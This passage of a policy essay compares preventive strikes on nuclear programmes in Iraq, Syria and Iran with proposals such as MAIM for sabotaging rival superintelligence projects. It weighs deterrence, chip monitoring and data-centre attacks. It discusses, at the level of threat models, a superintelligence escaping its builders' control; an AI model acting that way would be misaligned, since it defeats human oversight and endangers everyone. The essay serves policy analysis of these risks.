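Israel's other peacetime raid is better evidence for preventive attack. On 6 September 2007 its aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria. American officials said it was a nearly finished reactor that North Korea had helped to build, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded in 2011 that it was very likely a reactor. Syria denied this, cleared the ruins and did not retaliate. There is no good evidence that Syria tried to build another.

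Israel had first asked Bush to bomb the site. US intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but much less sure that Syria had a weapons programme, partly because they had not found a plant to extract plutonium from the reactor's fuel. Bush declined and proposed diplomacy, although his own doctrine had called for action before such questions were settled.

The circumstances of Israel's raid on Syria's reactor were unusually favourable. Fuhrmann and Kreps point out that Syria, like Iraq in 1981, had concentrated its nuclear programme in one place. It also depended on foreign help, so it could not easily start again. Israel said nothing in public at the time, which allowed President Bashar al-Assad to deny that he had lost a reactor and spared him pressure to retaliate. His restraint suggests that he feared a war with Israel, so the raid succeeded against a leader who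 could probably be deterred.

Nobody knows what Assad would have done with a bomb. Civil war broke out in Syria in 2011, and the Islamic State later captured the area around al-Kibar. An operating reactor there would have been a serious danger however cautious Assad was, which is a good argument for the raid even if he could have been deterred.

*The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, weighs the benefits of preventive attack against the risks of a wider war and international sanctions. It also suggests that waiting may allow a better solution, as when Libya gave up its nuclear programme.

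### Iraq, 2003

The 2003 invasion of Iraq met neither of the conditions that had helped Israel in Syria. Iraq had no arsenal or active programme to destroy, and the United States set out to remove Saddam from power. If he had possessed the weapons American intelligence described, the invasion might well have provoked the chemical attack its planners feared.

Nearly 4,500 American service members died in the war and the occupation that followed, and violence killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. Shortly before the invasion, the White House budget director estimated that the war would cost $50 billion to $60 billion, but Congress had provided about $800 billion by 2014. In the inequality, the administration underestimated *K* more than tenfold and greatly overestimated *r*, since Iraq was not building a bomb. The Islamic State grew out of the insurgency, and American forces returned to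 fight it in 2014.

After the invasion of Iraq, fear of being next may have influenced Libya, which gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003, and Iran, which halted its organised weapons work that autumn. Defenders of the war can cite both cases, but Libya had been trying to escape sanctions for years, and Iran also had to deal with the exposure of its secret plants. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, while the United States was preparing to invade Iraq, and tested a bomb in 2006.

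Record thought that preventive war might encourage other states to seek nuclear weapons. He considered it "almost always a bad and ultimately self-defeating option" when deterrence was available.

### When states attack, and what they gain

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They found that states were more likely to attack when they thought the target might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Expected retaliation and international condemnation did not deter these states.

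The second finding may discourage threatened states from relying on conventional defences. If fear of retaliation does not stop attackers, a government in Iran's position may decide that only a bomb will. The finding also shows that attackers act on their fears, but not that those fears are accurate. Fuhrmann and Kreps think governments tend to exaggerate how irresponsible a nuclear-armed dictatorship would be. Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would act irresponsibly.

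In 2012, researchers thought an attack on Iran was less likely than news reports suggested, partly because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States. Their data suggested that states usually bomb another country's nuclear plants only if the two have a history of violent conflict. Direct fighting between Iran and Israel began in April 2024, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites fourteen months later.

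Fuhrmann and Kreps also studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks caused small delays. Wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important facilities were. The successful attacks came long before the target state could have built a bomb, when the attacker's justification under international law is weakest.

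These results come from a few very different cases. States also choose to attack the rulers who worry them most, and some of those rulers would have kept pursuing a bomb even if they had not been attacked. A programme's growth after a raid therefore does not prove that the raid caused it.

In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer argued that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear program is. A state that has only begun its research may find it too expensive to start again, while one that can already make its own nuclear material can rebuild faster and has officials and scientists with a stake in doing so. She warned that attacking Iran, which had the technology but whose leaders did not seem to agree on building a weapon, could lead it to acquire one sooner.

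### Iran after the attacks of 2025 and 2026

The bombing of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the plants at Natanz and Fordow, which had enriched all of Iran's known stock of uranium, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials said the damage had stopped all enrichment. The attacks of 2026 damaged the entrance buildings at Natanz and wrecked a plant that made heavy water, which certain reactors need to produce plutonium.

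It is less clear what happened to the uranium. The IAEA estimated in its June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent when the first attacks began. With further enrichment, that would be enough for about ten bombs. The IAEA could not say how much was left or where it was. Iran had stored some of it in tunnels at Isfahan, and satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance early in 2026.

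Iran may also have an enrichment plant that nobody outside the country has seen. It declared a fourth plant, at Isfahan, in June 2025, but Israel attacked on the day inspectors were due to visit. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, an Associated Press report from November 2026. Since the war, Iran has let inspectors into only one site, the Bushehr power station. It told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while Trump was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites again.

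Inspectors had been the best source of information about Iran's programme, and the attacks largely ended their work. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States complained in September that the International Atomic Energy Agency had been unable to monitor the highly enriched uranium at all for more than a year. They blamed Iran, which is legally obliged to admit inspectors. But a government planning to bomb another country's nuclear plants should expect that country to deny inspectors access afterwards, much as Iraq hid its weapons work after its reactor was bombed in 1981.

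American estimates of how long the attacks delayed Iran's nuclear programme have varied. Trump said in June 2025 that they had "obliterated" the programme. An early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment put the setback at "a few months", according to MPR News' *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025). Intelligence agencies estimated before the attacks that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and later raised the estimate to nine to twelve months, according to JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026). Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters in May 2026 that two more months of war, in which the attacks mostly hit conventional military targets, had not changed the estimate.

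These estimates are of how long Iran would need to build a weapon once it decided to. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies still believed that Iran was not building one and that Khamenei had not authorised it. The attacks may therefore have lengthened the time Iran would need while giving it a stronger reason to start.

There are signs that they did. INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* quotes an October 2025 interview in which Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Khamenei, said he would support building a bomb if he could return to his time as defence minister around the turn of the century. Ynet's *Iran's Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) reports that by July 2026 American intelligence believed the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, was seeking a nuclear warhead for a long-range missile. He might always have wanted one, but the attack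 that killed his father put him in a position to order it.

Iranian officials now discuss the question openly. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said on state television that the leadership was debating whether to keep its pre-war nuclear doctrine and that "no new decision has been made yet". Press TV's *Nuclear deterrence* (2026) reports his remarks along with growing calls to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and quotes Trump as saying that if Iran had a nuclear weapon he would be "calling the leader politely". Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, which may be advertising the debate to gain leverage over Washington. But the article's main argument, that Iran stopped short of a bomb and its enemies attacked it anyway, is hard for any Iranian opponent of a bomb to answer.

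Ben Ari (2026), in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted*, reported in August that the war was also draining American military stocks and political support. Oil reached almost $118 a barrel in late October. After the Republicans lost both houses of Congress in November, Vice President JD Vance wrote, "The reason we lost is the war." American intelligence analysts had concluded that the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

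### What a delay is worth

Defenders of preventive attack reply that critics set the standard too high by expecting an attack to end a programme permanently. They argue that a delay of a few years can be enough, because in that time the ruler may die, his government may fall, or he may make a mistake that ends the programme, as Saddam did by invading Kuwait. INSS gives this uncertainty as a reason to wait before attacking, but it is also a reason to value any delay that an attack produces.

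The attacks also reduced Iran's capacity to build a bomb. Iran has probably kept much of its uranium, but it has lost working enrichment plants and a plant for converting uranium into other forms, and a group of its senior weapons scientists are now dead. It has to replace some of this in secret while Israeli and American aircraft can attack almost anywhere in the country. A defender of the attacks could also argue that Iran was already enriching uranium far beyond what a power station needs, so it might have built a bomb even if nobody had attacked it.

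Delaying a weapons programme is a reasonable case for some attacks. The case is strongest for Syria, where the raid had few harmful consequences and the programme never recovered. It is weaker for Osirak, because the reactor was a poor route to a bomb and Saddam greatly expanded his effort afterwards. It does not apply to the 2003 invasion, because Iraq had no programme to delay.

For Iran, the answer depends on what its leaders would otherwise have done. If they were about to build a bomb, the attacks of June 2025 delayed it by roughly six months. Under the invented figures used earlier, where a nuclear attack is a hundred times as bad as the war and deterrence fails in 2 percent of years, the expected benefit of that delay just equals the harm of the war. If they had not decided to build a bomb, the attacks have so far gained nothing and may have helped persuade them to build one.

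The attackers can strike again whenever Iran rebuilds, and Trump has repeatedly threatened to bomb Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified site near Natanz, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026). Repeated attacks could add up to a long delay, but each would do further harm. The attackers would also have to find what Iran had rebuilt, with almost no inspectors in the country. Braut-Hegghammer doubted in 2011 that repeated strikes could be a lasting solution. She thought an attack needed to come with a settlement that addressed the target's fears, because otherwise its leaders would keep trying to build a bomb. Such a settlement would require Iran to believe an American promise not to attack, and the United States has now attacked it twice during negotiations.

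## The same argument applied to AI projects

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a scheme in which rival powers threaten each other's most ambitious AI projects. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had proposed it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper, published that September, compares these threats to the American bombing of Iran's enrichment plants three months earlier. Like the Bush administration in 2002, Hendrycks and Khoja want to stop a dangerous project before it is finished. But MAIM works only if threats restrain rival powers, and the Bush administration doubted that threats would restrain the rulers it feared.

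### Deterrence by sabotage

MAIM concerns superintelligence, a kind of AI not yet built that would far exceed people at nearly all intellectual work. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that introduced MAIM, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a government with sole control of a superintelligence could develop new weapons so quickly that it might overpower even nuclear-armed rivals. If the government lost control of the system, everyone might be in danger. Other states would therefore have a reason to sabotage the project whichever outcome they expected.

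A state might begin its sabotage by secretly spoiling a rival's training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. It could then turn to open cyberattacks, bomb data centres, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks suggests that the trigger should be an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help and so design their own successors. He and his co-authors argue that leaders who expect sabotage at that point will not try to get a superintelligence for themselves alone.

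MAIM's name imitates mutual assured destruction, but it works differently. In the Cold War, each side threatened to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state attacks its rival's AI project first, and the rival should give up because the project would probably fail. This is deterrence by denial, at least until the attacks spread beyond AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states would see a rival's sole access to superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence, and that an attempt to get it could count as an act of war. They call acting against such an attempt "preemption", the word Bush's officials used for preventive war. In 2002 the White House similarly wanted to adapt the idea of an imminent threat to weapons that can be used without warning. Under both arguments, a state could use force in self-defence while its enemy is still acquiring a capability, well before any attack.

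The White House, however, was alarmed by the character of particular rulers, while Hendrycks and Khoja are alarmed by what any ruler could do with such a system. In their view, a democracy can threaten other states as easily as a dictatorship can. They write that an American promise to use the system only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats terrorists and other "rogue actors" separately. It proposes keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities out of their hands, a policy it calls nonproliferation. This part of the strategy comes closest to the White House's flat claim that deterrence would not work against terrorists, though its remedy is export controls and better security instead of war. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article for general readers in TIME, separates the groups less clearly and describes MAIM itself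 as restricting the ambitions of both "rivals and malicious actors".

### What makes a data centre "rogue"

Two years before MAIM, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called in TIME for an international ban on developing the most powerful AI systems. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement violated the ban, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, quotes this line, the article's best-known.

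Yudkowsky used "rogue" to describe a data centre, whatever the temperament of the government that owned it. A Swiss data centre that broke the ban would count as rogue, but a North Korean one that complied would not. O'Sullivan had similarly wanted to apply the word to acts instead of governments. But treaties do not normally bind countries that never signed them, so the members would still be defining an offence and punishing outsiders for it.

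The proposal does not depend on any ruler being undeterrable. A government that expects an air strike if it builds, and peace if it does not, has a good reason not to build, so the members might never have to carry out the threat. Yudkowsky's case for force depends mainly on the size of the harm. He expects a superhuman AI built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, including its builders, and he accepted that enforcing the ban might risk nuclear war. In the earlier inequality, (*r* − *r*′)·*D* > *K* + *H*, his estimate of *D* is so large that even a small reduction in the chance of disaster justifies an attack. The White House's argument in 2002 had the same structure and the same weakness, since a large enough *D* can justify almost any war.

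MIRI researchers have since drafted a treaty for such a ban, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would halt the advance of AI before any system could automate AI research, and keep it halted until people could develop superintelligence safely. The researchers chose this early stopping point because they expect the hardest problems of controlling AI to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. The draft also discusses ways to find and monitor existing AI chips.

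Unlike threats alone, a treaty gives governments a rule that restrains their rivals too. Saddam Hussein refused to disclose more to inspectors in 2002 partly because he thought nothing he gave up would make him safe. A government that abandoned its best AI project under threat of sabotage might also fear that it was still unsafe, unless it could see that the states threatening it had abandoned theirs too.

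### Why a builder might ignore the danger

A leader might keep building a superintelligence because he accepts the danger, because he does not believe in it, or because he expects success to protect him from retaliation. Only the first reason resembles what the White House said about rogue rulers in 2002.

In the earlier worked example, the status quo was worth 60 to the leader and the prize 100. Suppose the prize is sole control of a superintelligence, but the system might escape his control and ruin everyone, including him. A risk-neutral leader builds it only if he thinks the chance of that is below 40 percent, while a risk-acceptant leader builds it if he thinks the chance is below 64 percent. If both expect a 50 percent chance of disaster, only the risk-acceptant leader builds it.

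That leader is gambling with the lives of his people, as the White House put it, and also with his own. MIRI notes that states are often risk-averse, so a high chance of losing an expensive project might deter a government even if the expected payoff favoured trying. But it also thinks fear or ambition could lead leaders to accept risks over superintelligence that they would normally refuse. MAIM is mainly about the United States and China, neither of which appeared on the American lists of rogue states.

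If the risk-neutral leader puts the chance of losing control at 5 percent, he builds the system too, though he may be very cautious by temperament. Like Hitler over the Rhineland, he sees a low risk where others see a high one, and he may also be right. Informed people disagree about the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

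Better evidence might convince this leader of the danger, but MAIM can work even if he remains unconvinced. He only has to believe that his rivals are frightened enough to attack his data centres. MAIM fails if disbelief is widespread, because governments that regard superintelligence as science fiction will not threaten anyone over it.

The third reason is the most serious for deterrence, because it applies even to a cautious leader who makes no mistakes. Mearsheimer and Walt's case for containing a nuclear-armed Iraq assumed that the United States could still destroy Saddam after he had a bomb. That assumption would fail for a leader with a superintelligence that could block missiles and disable an enemy's forces. He would have nothing to fear from retaliation, so wanting to survive would not restrain him. His rivals could deter him only while the project was unfinished.

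The wish to survive might even lead him to continue. If he expects a rival to build a superintelligence first and dominate him, stopping might be worth 20 to him instead of 60. He would then go ahead at any chance of losing control below 80 percent, and would look like a fanatic to outsiders even though he was still risk-neutral.

How far this applies depends on whether AI could give one state such an advantage. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence, and that others expect spies to make any lead short-lived. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether either leading country could get far enough ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of a few months could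 become overwhelming once AI systems were doing the research. Nobody has experience that would settle this. If Fearon is right, the older argument about survival applies to AI much as it does to a bomb.

### MIRI's conditions and the RAND objections

In *Refining MAIM*, MIRI's David Abecassis drew on the work of the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr to list seven conditions for deterrence. There must be a red line that a state has to cross to reach the forbidden goal. Outsiders must be able to monitor that line, and the threatening side must be able to communicate it clearly. The threatening side must also be able and willing to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh what the other side could gain, and the other side must take both into account.

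The White House doubted the last condition in 2002. Abecassis has some worries about it, but he mainly objects to the red line. AI companies automate their own research gradually, so a government could move towards full automation in steps, none of them large enough to justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues think that AI coding agents may already be the early stages. General improvements also advance the dangerous capabilities, since a model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too.

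Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. The lack of such an attack is weak evidence for deterrence, since perhaps nobody meant to attack the grid. Their stronger point is that governments can clarify the line over time by talking to each other, as they did with nuclear weapons.

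The sixth condition is harder to meet. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller objected that a state loses about as much by stopping its AI programme as it would if a rival destroyed it. In the example, if sabotage leaves the leader at 60, the same as if he had stopped, any chance of finishing makes the attempt worthwhile. If sabotage also wastes his investment and leaves him at 55, he still tries unless the sabotage is at least 89 percent certain to work. Saddam had just as little to lose by trying when he moved troops towards Kuwait in 1994.

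A state can make the threat stronger by promising to attack more than the project, but Abecassis points out that this turns denial into punishment and greatly raises the danger of war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could carry out even the narrower threat. He writes that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. He and his colleagues fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other so anxiously that a misreading could set off an attack.

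Hendrycks and Khoja think these critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. Rivals would spy on each other and consider sabotage whether or not the practice had a name, and an agreed series of steps would at least let them warn each other before doing anything drastic. This is partly right, but a government that has publicly committed itself to attacking at a certain point will find it harder to wait when its intelligence is doubtful, because waiting would make its later threats less believable.

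For the sake of argument, they also consider a rival that pursues superintelligence "at all costs", the nearest thing in their essay to an undeterrable ruler, though they do not expect any real state to behave that way. They argue that sabotage would still be useful against such a rival because it would slow the project and force the rival to spend money on protection. If the rival ignored every warning and hardened its data centres, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerence and could consider "sober next steps", which the essay does not specify.

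The argument that some leaders cannot be deterred could return here. Hardening is a poor sign of belligerence, because a state that only fears an attack will do it too. Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, disperse and defend its own AI infrastructure so that nobody can gain by striking first. A Chinese official who applied Hendrycks and Khoja's test to that policy might conclude that the United States was bidding for domination. Outsiders made a similar mistake before 2003, when they took Iraq's concealment of its weapons record as proof that it still had something to hide.

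### Data centres and enrichment plants

To attack a nuclear programme, an attacker must find it, have time to act, and destroy something the target cannot quickly replace. All three conditions are disputed for AI projects.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the most advanced AI projects are exposed to sabotage. These projects need billions of dollars' worth of chips, and the data centres that house the chips are so large and hot that they are hard to build underground, out of reach of bombs. Security at most AI companies is lax, so a well-resourced state can get at their information. Uranium is easier to protect. Iran, for example, has kept some of its stock in tunnels.

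But knowing where a data centre is does not reveal what its owner is doing with it, because the same chips can run an existing model for customers or train a new one. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's proponents admit, and Abecassis notes that developers cannot reliably predict the abilities of their own next model. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely. An inspector can weigh uranium and measure how far a plant has enriched it, but tests of AI systems are much less exact. In 1963 American analysts knew where China's plant at Baotou was and still mistook its purpose, and a foreign intelligence service could make that mistake about AI more easily.

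Hendrycks and Khoja propose inspections and ways of verifying where chips are. *Superintelligence Strategy* had suggested that a state could demand such openness by threatening sabotage. Abecassis calls this circular, because the state needs the information before it can make a believable threat. The state could instead threaten other targets until the rival admitted inspectors, but he thinks states would resist such blackmail. A mutual agreement to inspect would avoid the problem if both sides wanted one.

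The amount of warning could also be very different. American agencies thought in 2026 that Iran would need nine to twelve months to build a bomb once it decided to, after decades of work that outsiders could partly follow. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections put the time between full automation of AI research and superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time to act. Abecassis finds it plausible that the process could outrun any response, and he considers the start of automated research about the last point at which anyone could react. He would rather draw the line years earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. A line that early would give much more warning, but it would forbid a great deal of harmless work, and governments would have to threaten force when the danger is most speculative. Choosing when to bomb a nuclear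 programme involves the same difficulty.

Bombing a data centre would destroy its chips, which only a few companies can make. Hendrycks and Khoja say that powerful states could cut off supplies of the best hardware for months or years. But a trained model is a file, and its owner can keep copies elsewhere. If saboteurs corrupt a training run, the developers can return to the last sound version. Abecassis adds that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached, although the centrifuges were much more uniform than the hardware in the world's data centres. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, American and Chinese players routinely sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed down but continued.

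Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They expect deterrence to slow AI but not stop it permanently, partly because companies will improve their security and may use AI to find and fix weaknesses. Hendrycks and Khoja accept a temporary delay, hoping MAIM will hold back dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on something more reliable.

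The value of such a delay depends on the danger it is meant to reduce. A state that fears losing a race gains nothing if mutual sabotage slows both sides equally. But if the main danger is an AI that nobody can control, slowing both sides is useful as long as researchers spend the extra time making the systems safer. Israel did not face this distinction at Osirak, because only Iraq was building what Israel feared.

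### Whether states would fight over AI

Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines what might tempt a government to attack over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a wide range of tasks. A later version of the RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analyses three scenarios and finds a low probability of war in each. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to stop a rival from gaining one.

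That finding suggests that the leader is more likely to attack than the desperate rival people usually imagine. A government that already had AGI would know what AGI could do, and might expect to win with fewer losses. While the United States had a nuclear monopoly, until 1949, some Americans argued for war before the Soviet Union could build a bomb. The United States did not attack, which is one reason to think the overall risk is low.

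The newsletter Import AI reports the study's warning that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders think AGI will bring a decisive advantage. Advisers who explain the power of advanced AI to officials could therefore make war more likely, even if they also make officials take its dangers more seriously. Yet under MAIM, officials are supposed to understand those stakes so that they will deter each other.

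Rendall and colleagues took up the question again in October 2026. They doubt that leaders would start a war over a technology that many of them still regard as science fiction, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival. The two leading AI powers also have nuclear weapons, so an open attack on either's data centres would be extremely dangerous. But states have risked nuclear war before to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be most likely to take that risk if a rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is claimed by China.

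A war over AI could begin even if every leader involved can be deterred. Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to live, yet their governments came close to war in 1962 because each feared what the other would soon be able to do. AI could create the same fear, so some recent work concentrates on reassurance. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that the United States persuade its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to "trample" them, and suggests that making them somewhat more confident of this might be enough to prevent a war. Mazarr goes further and proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects.

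Such promises face the difficulty Saddam raised in 1991, when he said he had no guarantees if he withdrew from Kuwait. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any rival would trust such a promise. Mazarr agrees that promises alone would not be enough, and he relies more on making societies and AI systems hard to disable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a similar plan, modelled on the measures that steadied the Cold War, to enable the United States to survive a rival's breakthrough without having to prevent it. This requires less from intelligence services than MAIM does, but it fails if a superintelligence could overwhelm any defence.

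Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the AI race as a series of games and finds that risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. A government that thinks it might be destroyed if its own project succeeds has a reason to stop even if its rival makes no threats.

Official statements about AI have mostly been about winning. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and that Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They do not think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence. Mazarr finds that neither the US nor the Chinese government seems to expect a sudden defeat. If he is right, the fear that MAIM depends on is still weak in both governments.

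### Iran and the data centres of the Gulf

Iran has attacked data centres, though for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. In March 2026, during its strikes on Gulf states that host American forces, it damaged two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. These were not AI data centres, according to Landymore's *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers* (2026). A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), says Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

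In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named a more ambitious target, Stargate UAE. The Emirati company G42 is building the $30 billion complex near Abu Dhabi with OpenAI and other American companies. The video showed a map of the site, whose location had not been public, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight."

Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, has since made the threat at least twice. The first was in an October interview that Press TV published as *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026). On 30 November he told CNN that if Trump ordered new strikes, Iran would attack the AI data centres that American companies are building in the region. "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet," he said (Cook, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, 2026). He predicted a crisis worse than the one in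 1929, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East*.

Rezaei was threatening retaliation, which is ordinary deterrence by punishment, not MAIM. He chose the data centres because Americans have invested so much in AI, much as Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz because the world needs oil. He did not object to what the data centres might produce. His threat could work only if economic losses can deter Trump, so Rezaei, an official of a government that Washington calls undeterrable, was himself relying on deterrence.

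The threat is probably much weaker than Rezaei claimed. Stephen N R (2026) points out in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* that Gulf states have shown they can intercept missiles and drones, and that about half of the world's data centre market will be in the United States by 2030. Destroying buildings in Abu Dhabi would cost investors billions of dollars and might make share prices fall, but Rezaei gave no evidence that this could cause a depression.

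The attacks have nevertheless changed how the Emirates plan to build. The Straits Times reports that officials are likely to replace a single 26-square-kilometre campus with a network of sites across the country. They are considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings, with the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and the first part of the campus will probably stay where it is.

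Hendrycks and Khoja had argued a year earlier that protecting data centres would take so much time and effort that a state would fall behind in the race. The Emirates may now find out how much of both it takes. If they go ahead, the next attacker will have to find and hit many smaller targets, as happened in Iraq after Israel bombed Osirak.
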